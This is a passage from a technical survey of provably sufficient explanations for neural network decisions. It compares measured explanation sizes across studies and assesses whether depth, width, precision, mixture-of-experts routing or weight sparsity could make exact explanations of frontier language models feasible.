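Carter and colleagues also explained a recurrent network that predicts ratings from beer reviews. They replaced each word outside the subset with the average embedding, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network. For strong predictions about aroma, the median subset was 3.9% of the review and the largest was 17.3%. For appearance, the median was 2.6%. In a 150-word review, these medians are about six and four words. A single word, such as "vomit" for a bad aroma, could be enough.

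To test the replacement rule, Carter and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen word at a time, 10,000 times. Replacing the word with the average embedding or a random word left the prediction almost unchanged on average. Replacing it with a zero embedding or a padding symbol, or deleting it, changed the prediction more. This supports using the average embedding to replace one word, but a median explanation replaces 96% of the review.

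Bassan and colleagues report much larger explanations for BERT, a language model they trained to classify text. On IMDB film reviews, explanations averaged 28.96% of the tokens (words or word fragments) when a mask token replaced the rest, and 49.7% when random tokens did. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the averages were 39% and 53.69%. Backward selection on the film reviews gave 22.57%, nearly six times the median for beer aroma, though the model, the task and the replacement rule all differed.

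La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, compute provably smallest explanations. They chose 40 texts of up to 100 words and small networks that classify sentiment. The embedding of each word outside the explanation may vary within a box that contains the word's k nearest neighbours (here k counts neighbours, not features). The box also contains points that correspond to no word, so an explanation may be longer than actual word replacements would require.

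One of their two algorithms is the hitting-set search described earlier. It often failed to converge when the boxes were large, so they added attacks that change only a few words. These attacks produce small contrastive explanations, which narrow the search faster than large ones.

La Malfa and colleagues limit how far each word may move because otherwise most explanations would contain the entire text. In their example, "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation already consists of all ten words when each word may move by only 0.1 in any direction.

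Explanations from Anchors need to hold only with high probability. For fully connected networks on film-review sentences, they preserved the decision on 99.6% of random replacements on average, but only 12.5% of the explanations held for every point in the boxes. For convolutional networks on the same task, none held for every point.

### The measured sizes side by side

The table includes two exact results that Ignatiev and colleagues obtained for small networks. Sizes are averages unless marked as medians. The word and token counts are based on assumed lengths of 150 words for a beer review, 200 tokens for a film review and 25 tokens for a sentence pair.

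| Study | Model and input | What the other features may do | Share of input | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | small network, votes in Congress | take any value | 22% | 3.46 of 16 |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | small network, hepatitis data | take any value | 49% | 9.39 of 19 |
| La Malfa and colleagues | sentiment network, one review | move by up to 0.1 | 100% | 10 of 10 words |
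| Carter and colleagues, 2018 | recurrent network, beer aroma | take the average embedding | 3.9% (median) | 6 of 150 words |
| Carter and colleagues, 2018 | recurrent network, beer appearance | take the average embedding | 2.6% (median) | 4 of 150 words |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | three network types, CIFAR-10 | take the average pixel value | under 5% | at most 51 of 1,024 pixels |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Inception v3, ImageNet | take the average pixel value | 9.14% | 8,171 of 89,401 pixels |
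| Bassan and colleagues | small network, MNIST | shift at random | 0.65% | 5 of 784 pixels |
| Bassan and colleagues | small network, MNIST | shift by up to 0.12 | 1.42% | 11 of 784 pixels |
| Bassan and colleagues | small network, MNIST | turn black | 23.69% | 186 of 784 pixels |
| Bassan and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | shift by up to 0.12 | 12.99% | 133 of 1,024 pixels |
| Bassan and colleagues | ResNet50, ImageNet | shift by up to 0.12 | 0.46% | 231 of 50,176 pixels |
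| Bassan and colleagues | BERT, film reviews | become a mask token | 28.96% | 58 of 200 tokens |
| Bassan and colleagues | BERT, film reviews | become random tokens | 49.7% | 99 of 200 tokens |
| Bassan and colleagues | BERT, sentence pairs | become a mask token | 39% | 10 of 25 tokens |
| Bassan and colleagues | BERT, sentence pairs | become random tokens | 53.69% | 13 of 25 tokens |

### Why the sizes are not comparable

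In the three MNIST rows, which use the same architecture and the same kind of image, the average explanation has 5, 11 or 186 pixels depending on the replacement rule. Bassan and colleagues trained a separate network for each rule, so part of the difference may come from training.

An explanation that preserves a decision under one rule for changing the other features may fail under another. The 11-pixel explanations survived 99% of attacks with small shifts, but preserved the decision for only 12% of images when the other pixels turned black. The 186-pixel explanations, made for black pixels, also survived 99% of the attacks with small shifts. For BERT on sentence pairs, explanations made for mask tokens preserved the decision for 96% of inputs when mask tokens replaced the other tokens, and for 45% when random tokens did.

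The 5-pixel and 11-pixel explanations are small because the other pixels hardly change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white stroke stays at 0.88 or above, and the digit remains easy to see. If no small change to the pixel values across the whole image can alter the decision, even the empty set is a sufficient explanation under this rule. A tiny explanation is therefore evidence that the network's decision is robust to small changes, but not that a few pixels determine it.

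For a fixed network, allowing larger shifts can never make the smallest explanation smaller. The measured sizes don't follow this pattern because they come from separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the average explanation covered 10.2% of the image for shifts of up to 0.01, 0.91% for 0.05 and 35.9% for 0.3. Changing only the attack's step size varied the average from 7.2% to 19.7%.

The size of explanations also depends on how strongly size is penalized. When Bassan and colleagues made the penalty very weak, explanations settled at half of the image. They attribute this to the random starting weights together with the 0.5 cut-off that decides which features enter the explanation.

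Percentages also depend on what counts as a feature. When each feature was a two-by-two patch of pixels, the average MNIST explanation was 4.26% of the image, or about eight patches. That is fewer features than the 11 used when each pixel was a feature, but the patches contain about 33 pixels.

### Overinterpretation and unfamiliar inputs

A CIFAR-10 photograph with 95% of its pixels masked is unlike anything in the training data. A network still assigns it a class, and may do so with high confidence for reasons that have little to do with how it classifies whole photographs. Bassan and colleagues raise this concern about all methods that mix original and replacement values.

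Carter and colleagues gave networks only the 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 image that backward selection ranked highest. ResNet18 classified these images with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for full images, and its average confidence was slightly higher. Four people who saw 100 of the reduced images classified 19.2% of them correctly, compared with roughly 94% for people who see full images.

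Overinterpretation occurs when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person. On ImageNet, the pixels sufficient for the classifier's decision often lay near the image border. For a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table.

Such pixel subsets could reflect real regularities in the data or only the network's odd behaviour on masked images. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the 5% subsets alone. The new ResNet18 networks reached 95.0% accuracy on the matching subsets of test images, while networks trained on random 5% subsets reached 51.3%. The researchers conclude that the selected pixels carry real statistical signals.

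In this test, the original network chose which pixels to keep after processing the whole image, so the positions of those pixels can reveal its decision. If it always kept pixels on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, a new network could tell the two apart without using their colours. The gap between 51.3% and 95.0% may therefore come partly from better pixels and partly from what their positions reveal.

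The subsets also transferred poorly between networks trained on full images. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from different starting weights, classified the first network's subsets with only 25.8% accuracy. So even if the pixels carry a real signal, another network with similar accuracy may not use it.

At every confidence threshold, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets on average than correctly classified ones, so a small subset was not a sign of a good decision. Averaging several networks raised both accuracy and subset size. Randomly removing 20% of the pixels during training and testing also made the subsets larger and improved accuracy on corrupted images by about six percentage points. Carter and colleagues suggest that the missing pixels disrupt misleading signals. Another possible reason is that the networks had learned to handle masked images.

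### How many candidates the sizes leave

The running time of enumeration depends on the number of features in the explanation, not on their share of the input. In the next table, k is the measured explanation size, rounded to a whole number of features. Where a heuristic found the explanation, the true minimum may be smaller.

| Measurement | n | k | Sets of k features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress, any value | 16 | 3 | 560 |
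| Beer aroma, average embedding | 150 | 6 | 14.3 billion |
| MNIST, random shifts | 784 | 5 | 2.4 trillion |
| MNIST, shifts up to 0.12 | 784 | 11 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| MNIST, black pixels | 784 | 186 | about 10^185 |
| ImageNet, shifts up to 0.12 | 50,176 | 231 | about 10^638 |
| ImageNet, average pixel value | 89,401 | 8,171 | a number with nearly 12,000 digits |

At a million sets per second, checking every candidate would take about four hours for the beer review, 28 days for the 5-pixel digit and 51 billion years for the 11-pixel digit. This speed is plausible only when a single run of a small model is enough to check each candidate, as with the average embedding. Random shifts require many samples per candidate, and shifts of up to 0.12 require an attack or a verifier.

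Assuming a small k is therefore reasonable for short texts and for tables with few columns, although a table with 16 binary columns has only 65,536 possible inputs, so the assumption is unnecessary there. For images, explanations that cover less than 1% of the input can still be far too large to find by enumerating subsets. Backward selection can find subsets of this size because it follows a single path through the candidates, but it does not guarantee that the result is the smallest.

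### How much context a language model needs

For language models, a related question is how much of the preceding text a prediction requires. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) defines the minimal context length as the smallest number of final tokens from which a model still predicts the next token correctly and confidently. The explanation must be an unbroken run of text ending at the last token, and the replacement rule is to delete everything before it.

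This restriction makes the search easy, because a text of 100,000 tokens has only 100,000 such runs and a program can try them from the shortest upwards. A shortened text is also closer to ordinary text than one with most of its words masked. But the minimal context can be much longer than the smallest set of tokens. If the next word is a name that appears only in the first sentence, the run may have to include almost the whole text, even though a few dozen tokens might be enough.

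*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) studies self-attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the tokens in its context and combines information from them. The experiments limit how many tokens each attention operation keeps, though these can be scattered across the context, and measure how many it needs for the model to predict text about as well as it does without the limit. As the context grew, this number rose, but it fell as a share of the context over the tested range. Longer contexts also contained more useful information, so competition between tokens may not be the only cause of the increase.

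This number is not the size of a sufficient reason. Each attention operation selects its own tokens, so together the operations may use far more of the context than any one of them does. The test also measures average prediction quality, so it guarantees nothing about any single decision.

The trend still matters for k as a parameter, because k can grow even as its share of the context falls. If k grew with the square root of n, for example, a context 100 times as long would need ten times as many tokens in the explanation, although their share would fall to a tenth of its earlier value. The exponent in the enumeration bound would also be ten times as large.

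## Which quantities frontier models could keep small

A language model that takes a million tokens as input is far too large for exhaustive search, but it might be small in other ways, such as its number of layers or the number of bits in each weight. To treat it as a classifier, we can ask it a question with two possible answers, such as whether a message breaks a rule, and take the more probable answer as the decision. Each input token is then a feature whose possible values are the tokens in the model's vocabulary.

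Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the architecture of their largest models, so the figures here come from open-weight models, which anyone can download. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 61 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168. The hidden dimension is the number of values that represent each token between layers. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the model card of the same name lists 93 layers and the same hidden dimension.

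| Quantity | Published values | Result that needs it to be small | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features (tokens of context) | about 1 million in both models | the 2^n algorithm | feasible only for a few passages |
| Layers | 61 and 93 | the depth hierarchy for contrastive explanations | fixed, but no help alone |
| Width (hidden dimension) | 7,168 in both | compilation by width | far too large |
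| Bits per weight | 4 and 8 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro | running totals | small, but useful only with small width |
| Experts per token | 6 of 384 and 16 of 896 | merging a few ensemble members | small, but the choice varies with the input |
| Nonzero weights | about 1 in 1,000 in small research models | algorithms for small treewidth | not yet possible at this scale |

The verdicts are inferences, because the results in the third column concern trees, rules and plain feed-forward networks, while both of these models are transformers. Each transformer layer combines information across tokens by self-attention and then processes each token in a feed-forward block.

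### Context length and passages

Kimi K3 accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens from a vocabulary of about 160,000. At that length, the number of sets of token positions has more than 315,000 digits, and the number of possible texts has more than five million digits. The 2^n algorithm could therefore be feasible only if the tokens are grouped into far fewer features.

Suppose a user divides a full context into ten passages and runs the model on every subset of them, which takes 1,024 runs. By a common rule of thumb, a run needs about two operations per active parameter for each token, and Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters. On a processor that performs 10^15 operations per second, the runs would take about 31 hours, not counting the computation for attention. With 20 passages, the runs would take 3.6 years on one processor or about 1.3 days on a thousand.

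Each of the 20 passages still has about 52,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. Splitting one of them into 20 parts gives 39 features and multiplies the number of runs by 524,288. The user can avoid this increase by leaving the other 19 passages unchanged, but then the explanation is not guaranteed to hold for texts where any of those passages is missing. In either case, the guarantee covers only deletions, not rewritten passages.

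For a short prompt of 1,000 tokens in 20 sentences, all the runs together take only about 30 hours on the same processor. Exact sentence-level explanations are therefore practical for an important decision, but not for every message that a service handles.

### Depth

The number of layers does not grow with the input, but keeping it small does not make small explanations easy to find, because the problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer. For contrastive explanations, the theorem of Barceló and colleagues places plain ReLU networks with 93 layers between levels 30 and 97 of the majority hierarchy. These bounds are too loose to separate 93-layer networks from 63-layer ones, and neither case has a fast algorithm.

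Froese and colleagues also treat the number of layers as the parameter. They prove that deciding whether a ReLU network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single real-valued input, provided that the number of layers can grow. For a network with one input and 92 hidden layers of 7,168 units, the upper limit on the number of linear regions is about 5 × 10^354, so listing them does not help. Kimi K3 has no linear regions to list, because its feed-forward units use a smooth function instead of ReLU.

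The layer count also understates the depth of a model that reasons in writing before it answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs its 61 layers again for every token it writes, so after 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the decision may depend on a chain of 610,000 layers.

### Width

Marzouk and colleagues' method for compiling binarized networks takes time R^w times a polynomial, where w is the width and R is the largest threshold of any unit. If R = 3 and w = 7,168, R^w is about 10^3,420. With the same R, a budget of 10^12 steps allows a width of about 25.

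Even 7,168 understates a transformer's width, because width in the theorem includes every unit in a layer and a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives about 7.2 million values between two layers. The feed-forward blocks are wider still, and in Kimi K3 the parts of a block that run on one token have 55,296 hidden units.

The compiled chain for a trained network could be much smaller than this bound, as a merged ensemble of trees can be much smaller than the product of its members' sizes, but it would have to be smaller by thousands of orders of magnitude to be usable.

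### Precision

DeepSeek stores the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts in 4 bits and most other parameters in 8. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model card of an earlier trillion-parameter model, reports 4-bit integer weights and quantization during the later stages of training. A 4-bit weight has at most 16 possible values.

Small weights make the method of running totals practical for a single unit. If a unit reads 7,168 binary features with integer weights from −8 to 7, its total can take at most 57,345 values, so a table of totals is easy to store. Two units have up to 3.3 billion pairs of totals, and three units have up to about 1.9 × 10^14 triples. These counts assume plain integer weights, but quantized models usually multiply each group of weights by its own scale factor.

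Precision is thus the only quantity in the table already about as small as the theory could require, but low precision alone removes none of the hardness. The networks in the hardness proofs for one hidden layer need only the weights 1 and −1, which fit in 4 bits.

### Experts that change with the input

A mixture-of-experts model divides a feed-forward block into many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Most of its parameters are therefore unused for any given token.

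| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

The theorems on ensembles assume that the same members vote on every input. A mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts separately for each token, so 16 active experts can't be treated as an ensemble with 16 members. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how Kimi K3 chooses them. A router computes a score for each of the 896 experts from the token's 7,168 values, adds a correction for each expert and selects the 16 experts with the highest corrected scores. There are about 7 × 10^33 possible selections for one token in one layer. Two further experts run on every token.

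For example, suppose a classifier has binary features x, y and z and two experts. If x = 0, the router picks the first expert, which returns y. If x = 1, it picks the second, which returns z. The input x = 0, y = 1, z = 0 receives the decision 1. The active expert uses only y, but {y} is not a sufficient reason, because changing x to 1 activates the second expert and changes the decision to 0. The smallest sufficient reason is {x, y}, which includes the feature that controls the router.

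The first three mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro use a fixed rule to assign experts by the token's identity, so fixing a token in an explanation also fixes its experts in those layers. Later layers choose experts using scores that depend on values attention has already mixed with information from other tokens, so changing a token outside the explanation can send a fixed token to different experts.

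The problem also stays hard in the worst case when only one expert is active, even if every expert is a constant. Given a CNF formula, we can build a classifier with one expert per clause that always returns 0, and one extra expert that always returns 1. The router picks the expert with the highest score. The extra expert scores 0, and each of the others scores 1/2 minus the number of true literals in its clause. If some clause is false, its expert scores 1/2, so the router picks an expert that returns 0. Otherwise it picks the extra expert. The classifier therefore returns 1 exactly when the formula is true. An input that violates a clause is classified as 0, so the empty set is a sufficient reason for that result exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, which is coNP-hard to decide.

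### Networks with few connections

Mixture-of-experts models leave most weights unused on a given token, but nearly all of their weights are nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

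The models were small. Most had eight layers, a hidden dimension of 2,048 and a context of 256 tokens, and all were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units, that could still do the task to a given accuracy with every other unit frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same training loss.

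The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. A node is a single unit or channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight. One unit detects a quotation mark and another records which kind it is. An attention head then copies the kind to the end of the string. A second circuit, which counts how deeply lists are nested, has seven nodes and four edges in its simplified form.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar capability. Making a model sparser at a fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, while increasing its size with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. They had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later survey, still describes this as a challenge.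 If only one in 1,000 of Kimi K3's weights were nonzero, it would still have 2.8 billion nonzero weights, at least 28 times as many as that.

A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one by one, which is not true of dense models. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina instead limit the number of active units. Their main model, trained on children's stories, has five layers of 8,192 feed-forward units each, and at most eight units per layer are active for any token.

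For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 units were enough to keep 95% of the model's probability for "eat". Removing those 11 units left 20% of that probability, so other units also contributed. Of 15 further prompts, 14 reached 95% with at most 50 units, and the median was 12. According to the fitted trend, reducing the active units from 64 to eight requires layers about 2.3 times as wide for the same loss. But the set of active units changes with the input, as the set of active experts does.

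A circuit of this kind is not a sufficient reason, because it consists of units inside the network instead of input features. The tests also measure its average performance on a task, which does not show that a decision stays the same for every completion of the input.

### Few edges or small treewidth

The theory could apply to sparse networks if their graphs had small treewidth, which measures how close a graph is to a tree. But a graph with few edges can still have large treewidth. A square grid with 1,000 nodes on each side has a million nodes and slightly fewer than two million edges, and no node has more than four neighbours, yet its treewidth is 1,000. A sparse model with millions of connections could also have a very large treewidth.

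Gao and colleagues measure circuits by their number of edges, and Korznikov and colleagues by their number of units. Neither number determines the treewidth, but for very small circuits the edge count limits it. A graph needs at least ten edges to have treewidth 4, so the string circuit has treewidth at most 3, and the simplified nesting circuit at most 2.

These limits apply to one copy of the circuit, and a transformer repeats the circuit at every token. For the string task, only the last token has to collect information from the others. If we treat that step as one extra node, removing it separates the copies. The treewidth of the whole graph is then at most 4, however long the text is. This argument would fail if every token collected information from all earlier ones.

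The limits also leave out connections to the rest of the model. The string circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that its four main components have. In the nesting circuit, the components in the simplified account have 283 edges, and other components that the account omits have 1,217 more. An explanation of the full model's decision has to allow for all of these edges, and 1,500 is too many for the count alone to give a useful limit on treewidth.

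Besides small treewidth, the algorithm described earlier requires step units and small integer weights. The sparse transformers use attention, and their units can output many values instead of only 0 or 1. Extending the algorithm to them would require at least a way to round these values without changing any decision.

### Explaining a substitute

If explaining the large model is infeasible, one can explain a simpler classifier instead. The simplest candidate is a linear classifier that takes the model's 7,168 internal values for the last token as input and predicts, for example, whether the text is harmful. If each value has a known range, the greedy method for perceptrons finds a smallest sufficient reason by sorting 7,168 numbers.

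When the linear classifier makes the decision, this is an exact explanation of the last step of the decision. But it consists of internal values rather than words, and finding which words force those values still requires analysing the large model. The explanation may also be longer than necessary, because it has to hold even for combinations of values that no text produces.

Another candidate is a smaller copy of the model. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) turns GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20.9 billion parameters, into a dense model with 3.6 billion, the number that the original uses per token. The copy has no router, so the same units run on every input. It needs fewer resources to run but is still far too wide for compilation.

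In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep the original architecture and replace a dense weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. They did this for single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and for all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model. The product only approximates the original matrix, and errors could accumulate when they replaced many matrices at once, so in that case they retrained the nonzero entries.

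A proof about a substitute carries over to the model only if the two agree on every completion of the explanation. High average agreement does not ensure this. Suppose a model and its substitute have 100 binary features and agree on 99.9% of all inputs, and a set of ten features is a sufficient reason for the substitute's decision. The set's completions make up 1/1,024 of all inputs, or slightly less than 0.1%, so the model could disagree with the substitute on all of them except the original input.

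For short explanations, part of the guarantee still holds. If the model and its substitute agree on the original input but disagree on a fraction ε of all inputs, a sufficient reason with k binary features for the substitute preserves the model's decision on at least a fraction 1 − ε × 2^k of its completions. For ε = 0.1% and k = 5, this is 96.8%. When the features are tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000, the factor 2^k becomes 160,000^k. Even with a single fixed token, the bound then guarantees nothing unless the two disagree on fewer than one in 160,000 of all possible token sequences, and tests on ordinary text do not measure that rate.

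Contrastive explanations do not have this problem, because one run of the large model is enough to check a change found with the substitute. For example, the nesting circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse model averages a signal from opening brackets over the whole context, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. It did, and the same method caused errors in dense models of similar capability. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark.

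A substitute can therefore suggest changes to test. Confirmed changes that share no tokens also give the lower bound on sufficient reasons described earlier. This bound holds for the large model itself, even if the substitute is poor.

### Worst cases and trained models

One view is that the hardness results rule out exact guarantees at this scale. If ten tokens of a 100-token prompt are fixed, the other 90 can be filled in about 10^468 ways. A method that avoids checking them all must exploit some structure in the model, and none of the quantities above is both small in current models and sufficient for a fast algorithm. Gao and colleagues also consider it possible that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply, in which case there would be no small circuit for an algorithm to find.

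The opposing view is that trained models are not worst cases. The hardness proofs build networks out of graphs and formulas, and training on text may never produce anything similar. A hardness theorem also describes how running time grows over an unlimited family of models, so it cannot show that any one model is hard to explain. Solvers have explained trained tree ensembles far faster than the worst-case bounds suggest, which supports this view.

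Developers could also choose architectures that are easier to analyse. Marzouk and colleagues cite a result by Jia and Rinard that limiting the thresholds of a binarized network during training makes formal verification more efficient. Korznikov and colleagues argue that very sparse language models may not have to give up performance, because mixture-of-experts models already make their feed-forward layers 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional rise in computation.

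The two views are compatible because the first concerns methods that must work for every network, and the second concerns networks that people train in practice. The evidence for the second view is much weaker for language models than for tree ensembles. The tree results are exact, but the language-model results come from small models on simple tasks, and they measure average behaviour with most units frozen or set to zero.

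Gao and colleagues expect that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, so they do not propose to train frontier models this way. One of their suggestions is to train a sparse model with bridges to a frontier model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take much less work than explaining everything the frontier model does. For an exact proof about the sparse model to apply to the frontier model, we would still need a bound on how often, and on which inputs, the two models disagree.
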